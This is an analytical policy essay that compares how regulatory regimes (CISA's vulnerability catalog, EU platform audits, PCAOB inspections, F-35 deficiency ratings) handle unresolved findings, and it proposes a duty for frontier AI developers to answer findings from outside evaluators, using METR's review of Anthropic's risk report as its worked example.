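Anyone can read the catalog and its deadlines, but only federal agencies had a duty to act on them. According to Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean*, the share of cataloged flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. If both groups had started at 20%, for example, the shares would have fallen to 5.6% and 13.8%. The figures come from CISA's assessment of its own program, and it did not publish the real starting levels.

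Edwards (2024) found a gap in the same direction in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, using internet scans of more than a million organizations by Bitsight, an outside security company. On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more of the cataloged flaws by the deadline than other organizations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies were on time in 53.6% of cases and others in 34.2%. Government bodies in general were slow, so the federal agencies' advantage probably doesn't come just from being part of a government.

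Still, the deadline may not explain the whole gap. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog, and Edwards did not check how the two groups compared before the catalog existed. By 2021, federal agencies had already worked under repair deadlines for six years. CISA also helped them by providing a dashboard that showed their open flaws.

The results were worse when repairs were difficult. Smart Cities Dive reported that another directive gave agencies 45 days to update certain devices. Only half had done so within six months, and agencies took two years to comply, partly because they had to replace equipment at the end of its life. CISA's catalog avoids many such cases because it includes a flaw only if a remedy is available. Its evidence is therefore mostly about getting people to install a repair that somebody else has already designed.

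GAO also found that the department hadn't consistently checked agencies' self-reported progress under other directives. Without that check, an agency's response doesn't establish whether it fixed the problem.

The early deadlines were also crude, depending largely on a flaw's age, although CISA could adjust them. In June 2026, CISA (2026) announced a directive that bases deadlines on risk, including whether attackers can reach the equipment from the internet and whether they can automate the attack. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and 14 or 60 days for many others. They can leave some low-risk flaws until the next major upgrade, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA had evidently concluded that treating every overdue repair as equally urgent was a poor use of agencies' time.

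These figures don't measure break-ins. CISA's Eric Goldstein told Congress that agencies' "attack surface" had shrunk by 79%, according to SC Media's *Federal network vulnerabilities curbed by CISA KEV catalog*. Having fewer openings to attack probably reduced break-ins, but attackers need only one and can move to flaws outside the catalog. CISA said in the 2021 directive that, of the flaws attackers ever exploit, they were already using 42% on the day of disclosure and half within two days. An agency could therefore meet a two-week deadline and still have had an intruder since the first day. The 2026 directive requires agencies, in some cases, to check whether anyone got in before the repair.

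### Audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it is meeting its obligations, such as reducing the risks its service poses to society. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor adds recommendations. The platform or search engine then has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out, or why it won't and what it has done instead. It must also publish this report.

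Auditing under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is probably the closest model for a duty on AI developers, because a company can disagree with its auditor but has to give reasons. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counted 19 companies that published audit reports in the first round, at the end of 2024. According to KPMG (2026), the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments.

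Platforms may have earned the better opinions by fixing what the auditors had criticized. But the DSA Observatory also found that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. Suppose a platform promises to answer 95% of user complaints within 24 hours and fails its audit because it manages only 80%. It could hire more staff, or it could change the promise to 72 hours. If the auditor accepts the new benchmark, either change will lead to a positive second audit, but only hiring more staff will get users faster answers.

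KPMG is itself an audit firm, and two years are too few to establish a trend. Its percentages don't track individual recommendations from one year to the next, so they can't show how many recommendations platforms carried out. There is also no comparison with smaller platforms that Article 37 doesn't cover.

The first round of audits revealed even less about harm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the platforms' risk assessments and the audits largely lacked specifics about the data, metrics and methods used to judge whether safety measures worked. Outside researchers also lacked the data to check for themselves. A platform could therefore carry out every recommendation and publish an exemplary reply without knowing whether its users were any safer.

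### Criticisms that stay secret if the firm fixes them

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Its inspectors look for mistakes in individual audits and for weaknesses in how a firm controls the quality of its work. The board publishes the mistakes soon after an inspection, but it publishes the quality-control criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, according to the PCAOB's *Remediation*. This period of secrecy comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 accounting reform law, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Publishes Extra Guidance on Remediation Process* (2024).

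The rule gives firms an incentive to fix problems by sparing them embarrassment if they do, which the other three regimes don't. The board decides whether the fix is good enough, so a firm can't avoid publication just by sending a reply.

Yet some large firms have repeatedly failed to satisfy it. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reported that, for the fourth time in a row, the board had published criticisms that each firm had not fixed. One round concerned Deloitte's policies on disclosing financial holdings, according to Ho's *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte for the Same Quality Control Problems*. Such policies matter because an auditor who owns shares in a client has a reason to overlook bad news. Public embarrassment puts pressure on a firm only if someone acts on it, and a very large company may have few other audit firms to choose from.

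Publication can also take far longer than 12 months, because the 12 months begin only when the board issues its inspection report, and firms can then spend more time negotiating over whether their fixes are adequate. The board criticized Deloitte's quality controls after inspections in 2021, but the public did not learn of the criticisms until February 2025, so a company that hired Deloitte in 2023 could not have taken them into account.

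The secrecy also makes the rule hard to evaluate, because the public sees only the failures. If a firm fixed nine of its ten weaknesses, the PCAOB would publish the tenth, and readers could not distinguish that firm from one that had a single weakness and ignored it. The board could solve this by publishing how many criticisms each firm had received and how many it had fixed, without describing them.

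The results for individual audits are public. Senators Warren and Whitehouse complained in a letter that in one year inspectors had found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined. The results for the four largest firms then showed a sharp and puzzling improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculated a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explained the improvement from 2024 to 2025.

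The calculation rules out luck but not a change in the inspections. Suppose that 40 of every 100 audits are deficient, and inspectors detect 30 of them one year and 15 the next. The published rate would fall by half even though the audits hadn't improved. The blog post left open whether the firms had improved, the inspectors had changed their methods or the regulator had become more lenient. There is some reason to suspect leniency. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that the PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024, and that members of Congress had proposed abolishing it. But one would also expect fewer enforcement actions if the firms had improved.

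Even if audits improved, that would not by itself show that investors lost less money to false accounts. Researchers would also have to check how often companies later corrected their accounts, and allow for the possibility that a worse auditor may find fewer errors to correct.

### How 19 serious F-35 problems became less serious

A recipient who has to reduce the number of serious open findings can fix some of them or relabel them. The US F-35 fighter jet program sorts the problems that testers find into Category I deficiencies, which may, for example, cause death, and less serious Category II deficiencies. POGO's *Pentagon Sweeps Potentially Fatal F-35 Design Flaws Under the Rug*, citing GAO, reports that the program still had 111 Category I deficiencies in January 2018.

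On June 4, 2018, a military review board moved 19 deficiencies from Category I, which covers serious problems, to Category II. If all 111 Category I deficiencies were still open, the move cut their number to 92, a drop of 17%, without any change to the aircraft. Ten of the 19 had no plan for a correction. POGO, an independent group that campaigns against government waste, obtained the board's minutes and reported that in several cases the board seemed to have changed the category without documented approval from the test engineers.

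These details come from POGO, not a government audit, and POGO was inferring the motive when it said the program was trying to avoid missing another deadline. *Watchdog Slams F-35 Program for Taking Shortcuts That Could Harm Troops* (2018) also reported that charge. The program was certainly planning to start full-rate production with serious problems unresolved. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, published the same year, includes a table of Category I deficiencies that the program intended to resolve only after that point.

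Lowering a finding's category can be the right decision. One top-category report, about excess pressure in the F-35's cabin, came from a single anomalous reading in a test flight, a source told Defense Daily, and the program later concluded that pilots in service were not at risk. If that is right, leaving the report in the top category would have distracted engineers from real dangers. METR also lowered one of its ratings of Anthropic's report, but METR had raised the issue itself, and it published both ratings and the reason for the change.

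On the F-35, the people under pressure to reduce the count of serious problems could also change which problems were counted. Lockheed Martin, the plane's manufacturer, later said it expected all the remaining Category I problems to be "downgraded or closed this year", according to Air Force Times. Either outcome lowers the count, but downgrading a problem is as good for a pilot as closing it only if the original rating was wrong.

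The program did have a more honest label, "no plan to correct", which it uses when a full repair isn't worth the cost. In December 2019, with the agreement of the armed services, it closed a report about a problem with supersonic flight under that label. This also left the aircraft unrepaired, but the decision not to repair it was recorded, so anyone who disagreed knew what to challenge.

A count of all open problems would also have been harder to reduce by relabeling. GAO has since charted the program's progress in closing deficiencies identified since December 2006. If such a chart covers both categories, moving 19 problems from one to the other does not change it.

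### Which features go with better results

The four regimes differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single feature. They also require different kinds of repair, from installing an update to changing how thousands of accountants work.

| Regime | What the deadline covers | Who decides whether the problem is fixed | Evidence of more repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air-accident recommendations | The reply | The NTSB | Recipients adopt most of them, but there is no comparison group |
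| Federal computer flaws | The repair | Agencies, with some checks by CISA | Agencies meet more deadlines than organizations without the duty |
| Platform audits | The plan | An auditor the platform hires | Opinions improved, but the reason is unclear |
| Audit-firm inspections | The repair | The PCAOB | Some large firms failed repeatedly, and the firms' successes are secret |

Setting a deadline for fixing a problem seems to work better than setting one for responding to it, at least when a fix already exists. Federal agencies missed many of CISA's deadlines but still did better than organizations that could see the same deadlines and were free to ignore them. The PCAOB also sets a deadline for fixes, and Deloitte missed it four times in a row. Rewriting a firm's internal controls is harder than installing an update, and the firm and its regulator can argue for months about whether the new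 controls are good enough.

Independent closure makes the results easier to believe and may improve them. GAO reported 87% compliance with an order under which Homeland Security checked the repairs itself. The NTSB can keep a recommendation open for ten years if it dislikes the answer. This doesn't force anyone to act, but it stops the recipient from declaring success. If the F-35 board had needed the test engineers' signatures, the engineers could have blocked the downgrades they thought were wrong, though some of the 19 might still have gone through.

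The evidence for publicity is weaker. The public can read every NTSB recommendation, yet hundreds stay open for years. CISA publishes a catalog of flaws that attackers are using, but organizations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures that Tenable cites. Publicity does let outsiders check the other claims. Anyone can count the NTSB's open recommendations, but outsiders can't work out how many of the PCAOB's secret criticisms led to repairs.

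Federal agencies fixed more flaws without the threat of fines, so fines apparently aren't necessary for some improvement. But those agencies answer to the White House, and CISA could order them to disconnect a computer they hadn't repaired. A private company might fear such an order more than a modest fine. The EU imposed its first major fine under the Digital Services Act in 2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, probably too late to explain that year's better audit opinions. None of the four regimes automatically imposes a large penalty for leaving a finding unfixed, so it is still unknown whether one would lead to more repairs.

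## What a duty to answer findings would contain, and the case for and against it

A duty to answer findings would require a frontier AI developer to record, for each problem an outside evaluator reports, what it will do, by when, and why. Nobody appears to have published a complete rule of this kind for AI, but several proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of one.

### Proposals for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent auditors could check developers' safety and security claims. A company could correct factual errors in the auditor's draft, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. Its responses would go into the final audit record "where appropriate", and unresolved disputes would go to a process such as arbitration. The auditor would also recommend remedies, but a company could respond to the draft in these ways without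 promising to fix anything.

The *EvalCards* framework comes closer to a duty. It would have developers name the team that answers challenges to their reported results and publish timelines for responses and decisions. A confirmed finding should lead to a correction or further evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for evaluation reports, includes a question about how the parties resolved reviewers' disagreements and what they changed as a result.

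The most detailed process is for a different kind of finding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors test whether a developer's staff understand the research that AI has done for them. The staff would answer questions in a meeting like a thesis defense, and the auditors would pass, conditionally pass or fail them.

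After a failure, the developer would pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the auditors had verified the fix. The finding would have a deadline and an executive responsible for meeting it. The team could appeal to a review board, but the pause would continue during the appeal. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release systems and have to roll back affected releases. The developer's own research leaders would enforce these rules, and the auditors would monitor whether they did.

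### The parts of a rule

A rule must first define which findings a developer has to answer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. A duty limited to compliance would cover a finding that a developer had stopped a promised test, but probably not METR's objection to the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey. The duty should therefore cover both kinds of finding, and recommendations too. METR advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all use of Claude Code but did not include this advice in its list of issues, so a rule that covered only listed issues would have missed it.

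The duty also needs a limit on who can trigger it, or a developer might have to sign a separate answer to each of fifty versions of the same jailbreak. Those who can trigger it could be evaluators that have an agreement with the developer, and anyone else whose finding the developer or a coordinating body has confirmed.

The evaluator should set the first severity rating, because the developer benefits from a low one. The developer could appeal to a neutral board, and the first rating would stand until the board decided, as in the process that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

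The rule needs separate deadlines for answering a finding and for repairing the problem. Ten business days might be enough for an answer, while the repair deadline would depend on the work required. The developer should also review every open finding before it releases a more capable model, even if the repair deadline is months away.

The permitted dispositions could be the five in the virus-filter example: fix, mitigate, accept the risk, defer or reject. Bodkin and colleagues don't allow accepting the risk. That is reasonable for gaps in knowledge, which people can close by studying, but no developer can remove every jailbreak. Bodkin and colleagues also include a useful status, "unable to assess", which applies when the audit meeting doesn't happen in time and restricts the work just as a failure would. In a rule for model evaluations, this status would stop a developer from avoiding findings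 by withholding access.

The person who signs a risk acceptance should be senior enough to stop the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer already approve each risk report as a whole. Under the duty, one of them would also sign for each serious problem the company decided to accept. The evaluator who raised a finding would normally confirm its closure, but another evaluator could do so if the first no longer had access.

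Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and giving the public a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. A log of findings could also have a full version and a public one. If the description of a finding had to stay secret, the public version could still include its number, severity, disposition and status.

### The survey finding in the proposed form

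METR found that when Anthropic asked employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the lowest answer they could give was "under 50%". The table compares what is public about this finding, mostly from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), with what the form would have added.

| Field | What is public | What the form would have added |
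| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | None | A number that later reviews could cite |
| Claim affected | Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | The exact version of the risk report |
| Finding | The lowest answer covers every chance below 50% | Nothing |
| Date raised | METR sent a draft list of disagreements on March 25, 2026, and published on May 8 | The date for this particular issue |
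| Severity | Significant | A separate rating for possible harm |
| Suggested repair | An option such as "<1%", or a free choice of percentage | Nothing |
| Disposition and reason | None | Anthropic's decision and why it made it |
| Person responsible | None | A name or job title |
| Due date | None | For example, before the next survey |
| Closure criterion | None | For example, the next survey allows answers below 1% |
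| Closure evidence | None | The next survey's questions and the spread of answers |
| Status for the next model | None | Open, closed or no longer relevant |

The form would have added little about the problem but a lot about Anthropic's response. That response soon mattered, because Anthropic surveyed its staff again for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published the results in April 2026. One of the 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether it had changed the answer options.

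In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave more weight to its daily experience with the model than to its staff survey, and said it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model. Anthropic may have been responding to METR, or its staff's answers may have become less reassuring. It also wrote that METR and Epoch AI, a research group, had tested the model and that it had "incorporated their findings" into its assessment. It didn't list those findings, so readers can't tell what changed.

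The form would not have made the 16 employees in the first survey better at judging the model, and only a new survey could have shown what they really believed. An entry marked "fixed" could even have misled readers if Anthropic had added a lower option but still followed up only with people who gave high estimates, a problem METR had listed separately. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review, and then the public might never have seen the finding.

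### The case for a duty

The main benefit is that a public log would let outsiders see when a developer's answer is overdue. In a 2025 article by Stanford HAI, Shayne Longpre said that the usual ways of reporting an AI flaw, by private email or in a public social media post, don't ensure that anyone fixes it. A developer could still reply with only "rejected, not material", but the evaluator could then explain why that claim was wrong. This would matter only if someone with influence over the developer read the log, and air-accident recommendations can stay open for years even though anyone can read them.

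A duty would also make a named person responsible for each risk. When several executives approve a long report together, each may assume that another has examined a particular weakness. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. This is only indirect support, because an executive who accepts a risk has different incentives from an auditor who reports one. A busy executive might sign many acceptances without examining each one, and an executive who feared blame might press for lower severity ratings. Requiring signatures only for the more serious findings would help with the first problem. For the second, developers could adopt Bodkin and colleagues' rule that failing an audit should not affect anyone's performance review.

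Finally, findings would carry over to the next model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated from a staff survey that the model made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but concluded that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled. METR's objection that people may be poor judges of how AI affects their work applies to this survey too. Anthropic had a good answer available, since it estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Ordinary survey errors would therefore not change the conclusion, provided Anthropic was right about how productivity affects progress. A log would have recorded the finding and the answer together.

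Old findings could pile up and distract people from new ones. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions state their assumptions and expire when these no longer hold. Dispositions could expire in the same way. An acceptance that relied on a model having little knowledge of virology would expire when the developer trained one with more. A finding about a survey would become irrelevant if the developer stopped using surveys.

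### The case against a duty

The most serious objection is that developers would learn to write acceptable answers without making anything safer. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual in which organizations produce records that auditors can check, and everyone feels reassured whether or not the underlying work has improved. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that rigid standards for AI could lead to box-ticking that misses real risks, and that companies may work toward whatever auditors measure.

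The rule should reject any answer without a closure criterion that the developer could fail. For the survey finding, it would reject a formulaic answer such as "We value this feedback and will keep improving our surveys", because nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this promise. A better answer would be "In the next survey, staff can enter any percentage, and we will publish the spread of answers", because anyone could check it when the next survey appeared.

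This works well for a jailbreak, because the evaluator can retry the attack. Power's objection is harder to meet when the finding concerns an argument, because the developer responds with another document, and the evaluator can only judge whether it is convincing. A rule can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it.

The parties would also bargain over severity, because a higher rating would burden the developer more. This can lead to deficiencies being relabeled, as happened in the F-35 program. METR's ratings leave room for argument too, since it rated no issue as critical although it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Some bargaining is useful, since a developer may supply evidence that justifies a lower rating. Publishing the first rating, every change and the reason for it would make it easier to tell whether a rating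 changed because of evidence or pressure. A neutral board to settle disputes would help more, but somebody would have to create it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that oversees AI auditors, modeled on the one that inspects US audit firms, and it could perhaps hear appeals too.

Evaluators might also soften their findings to keep their access. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR disclosed that its need for good relations with AI companies had influenced its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR still stood by its conclusions. A duty to answer findings could increase this pressure, because each finding would create work for the people who decide whether to invite the evaluator back.

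The usual remedy is to pay evaluators the same whatever they find, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still think its future work or access depends on its results. They propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for favorable auditors, and inspections in which a second auditor repeats the first one's work. A duty to answer findings can't solve this problem by itself, and without such protections evaluators might report fewer and milder findings.

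Written answers could also create legal exposure. A signed risk acceptance shows that the company knew about a danger, and people who sue it over a later accident could probably obtain the document, so its lawyers would want entries to be as vague as possible. But the evaluator's report already shows that the company knew, and a court may think better of a reasoned decision than of no answer. Legislators could also bar these answers as evidence in lawsuits for damages, as US law does with the NTSB's accident reports. Protecting the answers this way would be much safer than protecting the company from liability for the harm. Brundage and colleagues warn that any liability shield for developers must be scoped very carefully so that it doesn't weaken their reasons to reduce risk.

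Another objection is that developers replace models before deadlines pass. If Anthropic had been given 90 days to respond to the review METR published on May 8, its answer would have been due on August 6, about four months after Anthropic described its next model. But the survey method outlasted Opus 4.6, so the finding should have been attached to the method instead of the model. The answer would then have been due before Anthropic used the method again. If a finding concerns only one model, the developer can close it by showing that it has withdrawn the model and that the new one doesn't have the problem.

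The last objection is that follow-up would take time from testing. METR's first review of an Anthropic report began with 23 issues, 6 significant and 17 minor. If recording each issue, reading the answer and checking the result took four hours, METR would have spent 92 hours on follow-up. Spending four hours on each significant issue and half an hour on each minor one would reduce the total to about 33 hours. Small evaluator teams would still lose testing time unless their contracts provided for the extra work.

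The developer should do most of the writing, and the log can be simple. NASA suggests that small projects use a spreadsheet and deal with related issues together. Evaluators could also check a random sample of the minor repairs. If a quarter of a developer's claimed repairs were false, checking nine at random would give a better than 90% chance of finding at least one false repair, by the arithmetic Bodkin and colleagues use to plan their audits.

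### Lighter and heavier versions

The lightest version of the duty is "comply or explain", which lets a company depart from a code if it says why. Companies listed in London have followed their corporate governance code on this basis since the 1990s. The versions below differ in how much they would have required in response to the survey finding.

| Version | What it would have required | Main weakness |
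| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply or explain | New answer options, or a published reason for keeping the old ones | Developers can use stock explanations |
| Answers only above a severity level | An answer if the threshold was "significant", but not if it was "critical" | The parties bargain over ratings |
| Publication only of unresolved findings | Nothing in public if Anthropic repaired the survey in time | Outsiders can't see how many findings the developer fixed |
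| Hold on release for critical findings | Nothing, because METR rated the issue as significant | Evaluators may hesitate to use the top rating |

The number of findings a duty covers depends heavily on its severity threshold. Before any revisions, METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports contained 19 significant issues, 36 minor ones and no critical ones. A duty to answer significant issues would have covered 35% of these issues, and a duty to answer only critical issues would have covered none. "Significant" therefore seems the better threshold. Minor issues could be listed in the log without requiring a signed answer.

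Publishing only unresolved findings gives the developer a reason to fix problems quickly, and it suits findings that describe a working attack. The developer should at least publish how many findings it received and closed at each severity level, so that the public doesn't see only the failures, as it does with the PCAOB.

A hold on release could last until the developer has repaired the problem, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for failed audits, or only until an executive has signed a disposition. The shorter hold wouldn't guarantee a safer model, because the executive could accept the risk and release the model the same day. But it would prevent a developer from releasing a model before answering the most serious findings about it, and it would take the company very little time. The longer hold would give evaluators something close to a veto, and one mistaken finding could delay a safe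 model for weeks. The longer hold would be easier to justify if a second evaluator or a neutral board had to confirm the finding first.
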